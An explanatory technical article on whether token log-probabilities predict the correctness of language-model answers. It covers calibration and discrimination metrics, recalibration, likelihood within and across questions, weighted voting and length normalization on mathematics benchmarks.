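# Token log-probabilities as predictors of whether a language model's answer is correct

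## What token log-probabilities are and how a predictor of correctness is judged

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. To choose each token, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and some interfaces return the logarithms of these probabilities with the text. Developers and researchers have tried to use these token log-probabilities to predict whether an answer is correct, because the model has already computed them in writing the answer, and using them requires no second model and hardly any extra computation.

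Token log-probabilities measure how likely a string of words was, given the words before it. They don't directly measure whether the answer is true. How well they predict correctness depends on how one combines the token probabilities, how the developer trained the model, and how many of the probabilities the interface returns.

### Tokens, softmax and log-probabilities

Each model has a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of tokens or more. At every position in the text the network computes one real number, a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities:

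p(k) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential makes each value positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. The result is the next-token distribution. The program picks one token from it, often by a weighted random draw, appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer y₁…yₙ to a question x is then the product of the steps:

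P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A log-probability is the natural logarithm of one of these factors. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0, 0.5 has −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.61. Log-probabilities are never positive. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which helps because the product of a few thousand probabilities can easily become too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

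OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a tutorial for the company's programming interface, contains a short worked case. The prompt asked the model GPT-4o for the blue heart emoji and its name, and the model wrote fourteen tokens:

| Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Here | −0.0542 | 94.72% |
| is | −0.0044 | 99.56% |
| the | −0.000002 | 100.0% |
| blue | −0.0013 | 99.87% |
| heart | 0 | 100% |
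| emoji | 0 | 100% |
| and | −0.0383 | 96.24% |
| its | 0 | 100% |
| name | −0.00002 | 100.0% |
| colon and two line breaks | −0.1131 | 89.30% |
| first part of the emoji | −0.0905 | 91.35% |
| second part of the emoji | 0 | 100% |
| Blue | −0.0240 | 97.63% |
| Heart | −0.000006 | 100.0% |

The log-probabilities add up to −0.326, and exp(−0.326) is 0.722, so the model gave this exact wording a probability of about 72%. Nine of the fourteen tokens have probabilities above 99%. The least likely token is the colon with its line breaks, which is irrelevant to whether the emoji is a blue heart.

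The interface can also list the most likely tokens at each position, currently up to 20 according to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*. In another of the tutorial's examples, GPT-4o mini sorted a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra into one of four news categories. "Art" had a log-probability of −0.028 (97.2%), and "Sports" had −4.278 (1.4%).

Two versions of one model can give quite different log-probabilities for the same question, because training shapes the distribution. A base model has gone through only the first stage of training, learning to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning then trains the model on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question where a base model might simply add more questions. Preference fine-tuning, with methods such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) and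 DPO (direct preference optimization), moves the model toward answers that people prefer or that a model of their judgments scores highly. All training after the base model is called post-training.

### The probability of a text and the probability that it is right

The probabilities a language model gives to all possible answers, in every wording, sum to one, so different wordings of the same answer have to share probability. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the question of which North American nation has the most people, where "USA", "United States" and "United States of America" are all correct. Given the options "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 put more probability on "USA". When "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it put more on "Canada", which is wrong but is a more common form of words. The paper is concerned with competition from strings outside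 the list of options. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), these strings cannot change which option wins as long as their total probability is less than the gap between the top two options.

A model can also assign a wrong answer a probability close to 1. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, define confidence as the probability that an answer is correct, given the question and the response. They distinguish this from the likelihood of the text because answer tokens can be highly likely when they follow faulty reasoning. For example, a model that has written 8 − 7 = 2 will very probably give 2 as its answer. In OpenAI's tutorial, GPT-4o had to judge whether an article on Ada Lovelace contained enough information to say what concepts she built with Charles Babbage. The model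 assigned a probability of 99.59% to "True", although the article only partly covered the question.

Bayes' rule makes the relation between the two quantities exact. Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, start from it in their work on factual claims:

P(true | text) = P(text | true) · P(true) / P(text)

An ordinary likelihood score estimates P(text), which is the denominator in Bayes' rule for P(true | text). The evidence about truth comes from how much more likely the text is among true statements than among false ones. A common word or a smooth phrase raises both of those likelihoods and leaves their ratio roughly unchanged. A high P(text) is therefore informative about truth only to the extent that likely statements also tend to be true. They often are, which is presumably why raw likelihood works at all, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

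Most attempts to predict correctness from token probabilities use one of four signals. Sequence likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all tokens in an answer, or equivalently the sum of their log-probabilities. Length-normalized probability is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, exp(mean log-probability), which is 0.977 for the blue heart answer. Token entropy measures, in nats, how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" when a prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct.

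### Calibration and discrimination

Judging any of these signals requires a score s between 0 and 1 for each answer, and a label y that is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A score is calibrated if the probability that an answer is right equals its score, so that P(right | s = p) = p for every p. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Discrimination is a separate property that depends only on whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, whatever the values are.

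A reliability diagram shows calibration. It groups answers into bins by score, commonly ten bins of equal width, and plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average score. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. For example, a point at 0.9 across and 0.6 up means that answers with scores around 0.9 were right six times in ten. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. With log-probabilities, nearly all the answers may fall in the last bin, so the other points may be based on only a handful.

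Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and score over the bins, with each bin b weighted by its number of answers n_b out of N:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

The Brier score skips the bins and takes the mean squared difference between score and label:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (s_i − y_i)²

For both, lower is better. Discrimination has its own measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which has a simple reading in terms of pairs:

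AUROC = P(s_right > s_wrong) + ½ · P(s_right = s_wrong)

for one right and one wrong answer drawn at random. The half credit for ties, which *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) includes in its definition, gives a constant score an AUROC of 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Ten answers

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. The right answers all score 0.99 and the wrong ones all score 0.97. The right answer scores higher in each of the 21 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so AUROC is 1. With ten equal-width bins, every answer falls into the top one, where the average score is 0.984 and the accuracy is 0.7, so ECE is 0.284. A threshold of 0.98 would catch all three errors, even though someone who read the scores as probabilities of being correct would expect almost none.

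Now give all ten answers a score of 0.7. Accuracy and average score agree exactly and ECE drops to 0, but every pair is a tie and AUROC falls to 0.5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, use the same constant to make the point that calibration is a property of a whole population of answers and may reveal nothing about any single one. (They also cite the GPT-4 technical report as a rare case of a developer documenting what RLHF did to calibration.)

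The Brier score responds to both properties, but it is worse (higher) for the scores that separate the answers perfectly (0.282) than for the constant that doesn't separate them at all (0.210). The standard decomposition, in which the Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, explains why. Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution measures how far accuracy varies between groups of answers with different scores, and uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy (here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21). The first set of scores has the highest possible resolution, 0.21, but its reliability term of 0.282 outweighs it.

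Real scores show both patterns. Srey and colleagues tested likelihood scores on true and false statements with 24 models of up to 14 billion parameters, after linearly rescaling the scores to the range 0 to 1. On the English statements, perplexity, which is the inverse of length-normalized probability, had an AUROC of 0.72 and an ECE of 0.48. Sequence probability had a better ECE, 0.12, but its AUROC of 0.55 was barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

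Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found a confidence signal that behaved much like the constant 0.7. On 842 questions, of which models answered 28% correctly, they compared the confidence that models stated in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070), largely because it stayed near the overall accuracy. In nine of ten combinations of model and task, it never rose above 0.50 after calibration. But agreement had twice the resolution and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171).

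### Recalibration and what it leaves alone

Recalibration uses answers already checked for correctness to fit a function from raw scores to better-calibrated ones. Platt scaling converts the score s to log-odds, z = log(s / (1 − s)), and returns σ(a·z + b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) and a and b are fitted to the labelled examples. Temperature scaling fits a single parameter, a temperature T that divides the logits. T above 1 flattens the probabilities and T below 1 sharpens them. Both methods choose the parameters that make the observed labels most likely. Isotonic regression fits a piecewise constant function that never decreases as the score rises, choosing the one with the smallest squared error without assuming a particular curve.

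Applied to the ten answers (with the log-odds as the logit, and fitting and testing on the same answers, which nobody should do in earnest), they give these results:

| Scores | Right answers | Wrong answers | ECE, ten bins | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.284 | 0.282 | 1 |
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.210 | 0.5 |
| Temperature 3.8, the best fit | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.053 | 0.190 | 1 |
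| Temperature 5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.400 | 0.190 | 1 |
| Isotonic regression | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

ECE depends on where the bin boundaries fall. At temperature 5, the scores are almost the same as in the row above and the Brier score is the same to three decimals, but ECE rises from 0.053 to 0.400. This happens because 0.71 and 0.67 lie on either side of a bin boundary, so the right answers are now in one bin and the wrong answers in another.

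AUROC stays at 1 under all three mappings. A strictly increasing mapping f never changes AUROC, because f(s₁) > f(s₂) exactly when s₁ > s₂, and AUROC depends only on how the scores of right answers compare with those of wrong answers. When Srey and colleagues replaced linear rescaling with a sigmoid for their contrast between "true" and "false" likelihoods, ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.115 and AUROC stayed at 0.689. Ma and colleagues got a much larger reduction with isotonic regression, which lowered the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B's average answer-token probability on hard arithmetic problems from 0.622 to 0.064.

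Recalibration can still change how answers are ranked, and with it AUROC. Isotonic regression never reverses a pair, but its flat steps turn some pairs into ties, which can shift AUROC a little. Platt scaling preserves the ranking only if its slope a is positive. In one of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset that Ma and colleagues tried for P(True), the slope was −0.30, which reversed the ranking even though ECE improved from 0.058 to 0.032. Temperature scaling never changes the top option within a question, but when there are many options it can reorder questions by confidence. For example, suppose one question has two options at 0.60 and 0.40, and another has a top option at 0.62 and 38 others at 0.01 each. At temperature 2, the top probabilities become 0.55 and 0.17, so the second question goes from the more confident to the less confident.

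When choosing a signal, a poor AUROC is usually a more serious problem than a poor ECE, because a modest set of labelled answers can often fix the ECE. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) reports that methods based on temperature scaling had competitive ECE but still had unsatisfactory AUROC. Their temperatures, mostly between 5 and 10, lowered confidence on all questions alike until it was close to the actual accuracy.

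## Sequence likelihood across questions and among answers to one question

Sequence likelihood, the simplest of the four signals, is the sum of an answer's token log-probabilities:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

The sum of the token log-probabilities falls with every token. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the sum is −21.07 and the whole answer has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, even if it is correct. That is not a usable estimate of its chance of being correct, so raw sequence likelihood is useful, if at all, only for ranking answers.

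The argument for ranking answers by sequence likelihood is that a model learns from mostly correct text, so correct continuations should be more probable than incorrect ones. Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested this intuition in *When are likely answers right?* and found that it often held when they compared answers to different questions, but mostly failed for answers to the same question.

Earlier work on machine translation had found that likelier outputs can be worse. Translation programs look for the likeliest output with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the best few, a number called the beam size. A larger beam finds likelier translations, but *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) reports that quality fell beyond an optimal size, mainly because the translations got shorter. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019), Stahlberg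 and Byrne used an exact search to find the likeliest German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences. Beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. The exact search scored 2.1, and for 51.8% of the sentences the likeliest translation was empty. Much of the drop came from length, because each additional token lowers a translation's total log-probability. On about half of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne also forced the exact search to match the length of the human translation, and it scored 37.9 against 37.0 for beam search. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes an alternative that chooses a translation by how little it differs from other likely ones.

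### Four levels of comparison

Zenn and Geiping generated answers with eight decoding methods, which turn next-token probabilities into text. Four work token by token. Low-temperature sampling raises each token probability to a power α above 1 and rescales, top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability passes a threshold, and ε-sampling drops every token below a fixed probability. Beam search and best-of-N look for the single most likely answer. Best-of-N does this by drawing N answers and returning the most likely one. The other two, scalable power sampling and power-SMC, apply the power α to the probability of the whole answer, so likely answers appear more often but others can still appear.

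The fourteen models were the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3 in four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math and Olmo3-7B. The six benchmarks, with at most 500 prompts from each, were MATH500 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MMLU (only the abstract algebra, anatomy and astronomy subjects), MedQA (medical exam questions), HumanEval (short Python functions) and IFEval (requests that specify the form of the answer).

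"Does likelihood go with correctness?" is a different question depending on what varies:

| Level | Fixed | What varies | Decision it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a dataset | Model, method, settings | The question | Which answers to trust |
| Within a method | Model, dataset, method | The settings | How to tune the method |
| Across methods | Model, dataset | The method | Which method to use |
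| Within one prompt | Model, method, question | The answer | Which answer to return |

### Answers to different questions

With Qwen3-8B-Base and scalable power sampling, likelihood and accuracy had an almost perfect positive correlation on MATH500 and weaker positive correlations on GPQA, HumanEval, MedQA and MMLU. On IFEval the correlation was negative, so likelier answers broke the instructions more often. Across all the models, the pattern depended on the benchmark and on whether the model was a base model, and very little on the decoding method. On IFEval, base models had negative correlations, often large, while post-trained models had small positive ones. Zenn and Geiping suggest that the base models may have seen few instructions in training, or may fail to distinguish likely completions that follow the formatting rules from likely ones that ignore them.

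They are also surprised that the post-trained models did better here, because researchers usually consider base models better calibrated. The two findings are compatible because a correlation measures ranking, not calibration.

 

The apparent strength of these correlations depends on how they are calculated. For their main measure, a binned Pearson r, Zenn and Geiping sort the answers by log-probability into ten groups of equal size, average log-probability and correctness within each group, and correlate the ten pairs of averages. The averaging removes most of the scatter among individual answers. In their appendix, they repeat the comparison with Spearman's ρ, which correlates the log-probability ranks of individual answers with their correctness labels, and find the same pattern with less extreme values.

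The correlation between likelihood and accuracy can be much higher for binned averages than for individual answers. In an invented example, 500 answers are split into ten groups of 50. All answers in a group have the same log-probability, which rises by equal steps from group to group, while the number of correct answers rises by two per group, from 16 to 34. The ten group averages lie on a straight line, so the binned r is exactly 1, but across the 500 individual answers the correlation is 0.23 and the AUROC is 0.63. A near-perfect binned r on MATH500 therefore means that accuracy rises steadily with likelihood, not that likelihood cleanly separates right answers from wrong ones.

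Spearman's ρ has the opposite fault of looking small even when a score is excellent, because a label with only two values can't follow a ranking of hundreds of answers. If a is the accuracy, no two log-probabilities are equal and tied labels share their average rank, then for a large sample

ρ = √(3a(1 − a)) · (2 · AUROC − 1)

Perfect separation gives a ρ of 0.87 when half of the answers are right, and only 0.52 when 90% are. (The paper puts the ceiling at √0.5, about 0.71, which is the value for another rank correlation, Kendall's τ-b.)

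Likelihood predicted correctness better where the model was more accurate. Across all combinations of benchmark, method and model, accuracy correlated with the strength of the within-dataset correlation (r = 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones). The points cluster by benchmark, so there are fewer independent observations than points, and some other property of the benchmarks may partly explain the relationship. Zenn and Geiping conclude that a model probably needs to be fairly accurate before it can improve by training on its own most likely answers. When they trained Qwen3 base models this way, it often helped on MATH500 and gave mixed results elsewhere.

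### Tuning a method and choosing one

Zenn and Geiping compared the two most extreme settings of each method. The settings changed how likely the answers were, but the more likely answers were more accurate in some cases and less accurate in about as many others. No tuning rule held across models and benchmarks.

The baseline for comparing methods was low-temperature sampling with α = 4 (a temperature of 0.25). Every other method used its best setting, chosen with knowledge of the results. Even with that advantage, no method reliably beat the baseline across benchmarks. The power-sampling methods reliably found more likely answers, but these were not always more accurate. The token-by-token methods often produced answers that were less likely but more accurate.

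Zenn and Geiping are more optimistic about power sampling in their International Conference on Machine Learning abstract than in the full paper, reporting that its answers are often both likelier and more correct than the baseline's. In the abstract they also list beam search among the methods that often find likelier but less correct answers, whereas in the full paper it mostly found less likely ones. They explain in the full paper that their beam search program normalizes by length, so it wasn't looking for the highest sum of log-probabilities.

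### Answers to the same question

For the last comparison, Zenn and Geiping drew 32 answers to each prompt at α = 4 and computed ρ within each set of 32. The coefficients were spread symmetrically around zero, so likelier answers tended to be right on some prompts and wrong on about as many others. Only MATH500 had a positive average. Coefficients tended to be higher on prompts that the model answered correctly more often, but the spread was wide and overlapping.

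It may seem odd that a score can work within a dataset and fail within a prompt. Suppose a model gives five answers to an easy question and five to a hard one, with these sequence log-likelihoods:

| Question | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2, −3, −5, −6 | −4 |
| Hard | −22 | −20, −21, −23, −24 |

On the easy question, the wrong answer is less likely than two of the right ones and more likely than the other two, so AUROC is 0.5. AUROC is also 0.5 on the hard question. But across all ten answers it is 0.80, because the right answer is more likely in 16 of the 17 pairs that combine a right answer to one question with a wrong answer to the other. Choosing the most likely answer to each question would get the easy one right and the hard one wrong, which is no better than the average result of picking at random.

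*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) writes this as a formula:

AUROC_pooled = λ · AUROC_within + (1 − λ) · AUROC_between

Here λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both answers belong to the same question. In the table, λ is 8/25, or 0.32, and 0.32 · 0.5 + 0.68 · 0.94 gives the AUROC of 0.80. When an evaluation takes only one answer per question, as many do, λ is zero and the AUROC does not measure how well the score would choose among several answers to the same question.

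Good calibration doesn't help with choosing among answers to one question either. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets 95% of its answers right on easy questions and 5% on hard ones. Scoring every answer to an easy question 0.95 and every answer to a hard one 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of both, the AUROC would be 0.95. But the scores would be useless for choosing an answer, because all the answers to a question would have the same score.

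Differences in wording are a plausible reason why sequence likelihood behaves this way. The probability of a written-out solution equals the probability of its final answer times the probability of that particular text given the answer. If a model reaches one answer 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, the first factor contributes a difference of 0.69 nats in log-probability. Over several hundred tokens, the second factor can easily vary by ten nats or more because of phrasing and length, which have little to do with correctness.

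### Likelihood as a weight in voting

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, is a common way to combine several answers to one question. It returns the most frequent final answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a weighted version, in which each sampled answer adds a weight, such as the probability of the response, to the total for its final answer. Zenn and Geiping tried both methods with the Qwen3 models on three benchmarks and found that plain majority voting generally beat probability-weighted voting under low-temperature sampling.

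They explain this by noting that the within-prompt correlations centre on zero. Weighting votes by likelihood also counts probability twice. An answer with more total probability over all its wordings already turns up more often in the sample, so a plain count takes probability into account. Weighting then adds the likelihood of each single wording. With raw probabilities as weights, a vote whose log-probability is 5 nats higher counts as much as 148 votes at the lower value.

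Zenn and Geiping changed which answers were counted in a majority vote by drawing them with power sampling. Accuracy mostly improved on MATH500 but fell on GPQA and MMLU.

### Models that reason at length

Power sampling takes a lot of compute, so Zenn and Geiping limited every answer to 3,072 tokens and switched off the post-trained Qwen3 models' thinking mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In an appendix, they report that with thinking on and the same limit, accuracy mostly improved on HumanEval, MMLU and MedQA but fell on the other three benchmarks, most of all on IFEval. Many answers hit the limit before reaching a result, so the trial provides little evidence about likelihood in reasoning models.

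Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied five reasoning models in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, using GPQA-Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. They averaged scores over the tokens of each response. The score closest to likelihood is the log-probability of the top token at each position, whether or not the model chose that token. Another is the logit gap, the difference in log-probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. They measured AUROC within each question. Across questions, they compared pairs and measured how often the question with the higher accuracy also had the higher average score; guessing would again score 0.5.

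| Model | Top-token log-probability, within | Top-token log-probability, across | Logit gap, within | Logit gap, across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.493 | 0.640 | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.501 | 0.642 | 0.647 | 0.758 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.667 | 0.775 | 0.656 | 0.776 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.471 | 0.610 | 0.568 | 0.732 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.508 | 0.628 | 0.529 | 0.668 |
| Average | 0.528 | 0.659 | 0.615 | 0.740 |

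For four of the five models, the top-token log-probability was about as accurate as chance at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Gemma 4-E4B was a clear exception. Pooling answers across questions would have hidden this weakness. On average, 99.05% of the right–wrong pairs spanned different questions, so the logit gap had a pooled AUROC of 0.799 even though its AUROC was only 0.583 among pairs from the same question.

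Part of the advantage across questions comes from questions that a model always or never gets right, which can't count in the comparison among answers to one question. When Zhou and colleagues removed them, the logit gap's figure across questions fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its remaining lead over the within-question figure could have been due to chance. The top-token log-probability still had a higher figure across questions than within them, and that lead was too large to put down to chance.

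They also found more of the within-question signal near the end of a response. With 256 responses per question, majority voting reached 78.71% accuracy. Weighting each vote by the response's rank on the logit gap over its last 500 tokens raised accuracy by one percentage point to 79.71%, with gains for four of the five models. A token-based weight can therefore beat a plain vote, though this one used the logit gap rather than likelihood.

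Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found no such gain with eight samples per question. He tested seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Weighted and majority voting gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. One reason is that wrong answers often match. On MATH-500, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same problem matched with a probability of 0.379 with thinking off and 0.509 with thinking on. When wrong answers match, weighted voting can fail even if the weights rank the answers perfectly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one right answer with a weight of 2 loses to four identical wrong answers with a weight of 1 each. A score's failure to improve voting is therefore weak evidence that it can't distinguish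 right answers from wrong ones.

Plain majority voting is also a weak baseline on hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that it hurt two small models on 56.6% and 65.7% of GPQA Diamond problems. Using the log-probability margin of the answer token did not fix this.

Althoubi also fitted a linear combination of six signals, including the log-probability of the final answer's tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the weight on that log-probability was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on. He interprets the change to mean that once the model's reasoning has committed it to an answer, confidence in the answer tokens reflects that commitment, and greater confidence predicts error. In Qwen3-32B, the weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 and −0.379). But a weight can also be negative because the other signals, which include agreement among the samples, already account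 for what the log-probability would have contributed, so the sign alone doesn't prove that confident answers are more often wrong.

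## Length-normalized probability in mathematical question answering

If a model gives each token in a ten-token answer a probability of 0.9, the answer's joint probability is 0.35. If the model uses twenty tokens to give the same answer, still at 0.9 each, the joint probability falls to 0.12, even though the extra tokens may only restate the question. *Confidence over Time* (2026) calls this a severe length bias.

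Length-normalized probability corrects for this by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both versions of the answer.

A length-normalized score can still vary with length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on translation, summarization and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Longer outputs had lower sequence likelihood but higher length-normalized probability. On GSM8K, accuracy tended to fall with length, so normalization biased the score toward answers that were more often wrong. To correct this, they fit a straight line that predicts the score from the length, then subtract the prediction. For mathematics, they also add back the part of the trend that reflects accuracy, which requires labelled answers.

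Length alone can also predict correctness fairly well. In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) drew 16 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems from a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. Ranking the answers to each problem from shortest to longest gave an AUROC of 0.715 on MATH500 and 0.636 on GSM8K. Mallappa also computed each response's average confidence, using the top 20 candidates at each position rather than the chosen token. This measure predicted correctness no better than chance once the effect of length was removed. In this model, confidence on GSM8K fell as responses got longer, the opposite of the trend in Llama 3.1 8B, so one can't assume in advance whether confidence rises or falls with length.

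### What each way of averaging assumes

The arithmetic mean of the token probabilities also removes the automatic penalty for length. The two means agree when all tokens are equally likely and differ when one of them is not:

| Tokens | Joint probability | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
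| 199 at 0.99, one at 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The joint probability makes sense as a confidence score if every token has to be right and each token's probability is the chance that it is. Neither condition holds for ordinary prose, where many different words would do. The arithmetic mean is suitable when doubts add up and no single one is decisive, since one token out of n can change it by at most 1/n. One very unlikely token can greatly lower the geometric mean, which is useful if a surprising token tends to mark an error in reasoning but harmful if it is only an unusual choice of word. In the last row of the table, a single doubtful digit may decide whether a 200-token response has the right answer, yet both means stay above 0.97.

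*GLOBE* (2026), which describes a method for ending a model's reasoning early, opts for the arithmetic mean so that one unlikely formatting token can't veto an otherwise confident trial answer. It also derives a limit on what such an average can promise. If m tokens have an average probability of q, the chance that the model would have written something else is at least 1 − q^m. For 20 tokens with an average of 0.95, that is at least 64%. (Something else could still be the same answer in other words.)

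Tests comparing the arithmetic and geometric means have given conflicting results. *Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) found consistently better calibration with the geometric mean and attributes this to high token probabilities affecting it less, which reduces overconfidence. *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) scores a response by its least confident pair of adjacent words. Switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean within pairs lowered AUROC by about 20 points on 899 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset for detecting unsupported statements. With only two words in the average, one improbable word brings the geometric mean close to zero.

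For whole mathematical solutions, the geometric mean does slightly better. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability is Not Enough*, compared the two measures for eight models on four sets of competition problems. The geometric mean had the higher AUROC in 31 of the 32 combinations, but the averages were close, at 0.738 and 0.727.

### Five models, three datasets and four scores

Ma and colleagues varied both the mean and the tokens included in it. They chose arithmetic word problems because a program can check the final number. They used 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, 400 from GSMHard, which contains GSM8K problems with much larger numbers, and 300 from SVAMP, whose problems are short and mostly simple. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, DeepSeek-R1-8B (a Llama model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1), Qwen3-8B-Thinking and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Each prompt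 contained one worked example and asked for the final number after a fixed marker, so a script could find the answer tokens.

Each of the four scores comes from a single pass, meaning that it uses only probabilities the model computed while writing. Two average over the whole response, reasoning included, and two over the answer tokens alone, in each case with the arithmetic or the geometric mean. These are the ECEs for nine of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset:

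| Model | Dataset | Accuracy | Whole response, arithmetic | Whole response, geometric | Answer only, arithmetic | Answer only, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 0.824 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.166 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSMHard | 0.350 | 0.457 | 0.320 | 0.622 | 0.615 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SVAMP | 0.827 | 0.057 | 0.170 | 0.169 | 0.171 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GSMHard | 0.258 | 0.636 | 0.597 | 0.725 | 0.722 |
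| DeepSeek-R1-8B | GSM8K | 0.650 | 0.253 | 0.219 | 0.304 | 0.302 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSM8K | 0.958 | 0.006 | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | GSMHard | 0.810 | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Qwen3-8B-Thinking | SVAMP | 0.972 | 0.017 | 0.033 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | GSMHard | 0.701 | 0.266 | 0.256 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that whole-response scores had lower ECE than answer-only scores for every model and dataset. This is true in all fifteen cases for the arithmetic mean. For the geometric mean, there is one exception, Qwen3-8B-Thinking on SVAMP, and the confidence intervals overlap in some other cases. P(True), which they also tested, had lower ECE than the answer-only scores in most cases. DeepSeek was trained to put final answers in a different format, which Ma and colleagues think is the main reason for its low accuracy. Some of its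 apparent overconfidence may therefore come from correct answers that the script failed to find.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) reports the same ordering for nine reasoning models on two mathematics and three question-answering datasets. The geometric mean of token probabilities over the whole response had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.197, compared with 0.296 for the answer tokens alone. The gap was smaller on mathematics, at 0.102 compared with 0.147.

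UQAC traces the model's attention back from the answer to select the reasoning tokens that matter most for it, then multiplies their probabilities. Li and colleagues replaced each of these probabilities with the response's average token probability, so that the score depended mainly on how many tokens UQAC had selected. Average ECE improved from 0.308 to 0.236. Most of the method's benefit apparently came from how many probabilities were multiplied, and hardly any from their values. Both versions ranked answers less well than the geometric mean of all the token probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.616 and 0.667 against 0.738.

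### Saturation of the answer tokens

Qwen3-8B-Thinking answered 95.8% of GSM8K problems and 81.0% of GSMHard problems correctly. Its answer-token ECE was 0.042 on GSM8K and 0.190 on GSMHard, exactly its error rate on each, and Ma and colleagues report identical Brier scores. A score of 1 for every answer would produce the same ECEs. It would also produce the same Brier scores, because each wrong answer would add a squared error of 1 and each right answer would add nothing. Even with 30 bins instead of ten, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin was practically the same as the average gap, as one would expect if essentially all the answers fell in the top bin, above 0.967. The token probabilities are saturated, meaning that they lie so close to 1 that they hardly differ.

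The reason is that the model has usually written the answer before it gets to the answer tokens, as in the earlier example of 8 − 7 = 2. The answer tokens then only copy the number from the line above, whether or not it is right.

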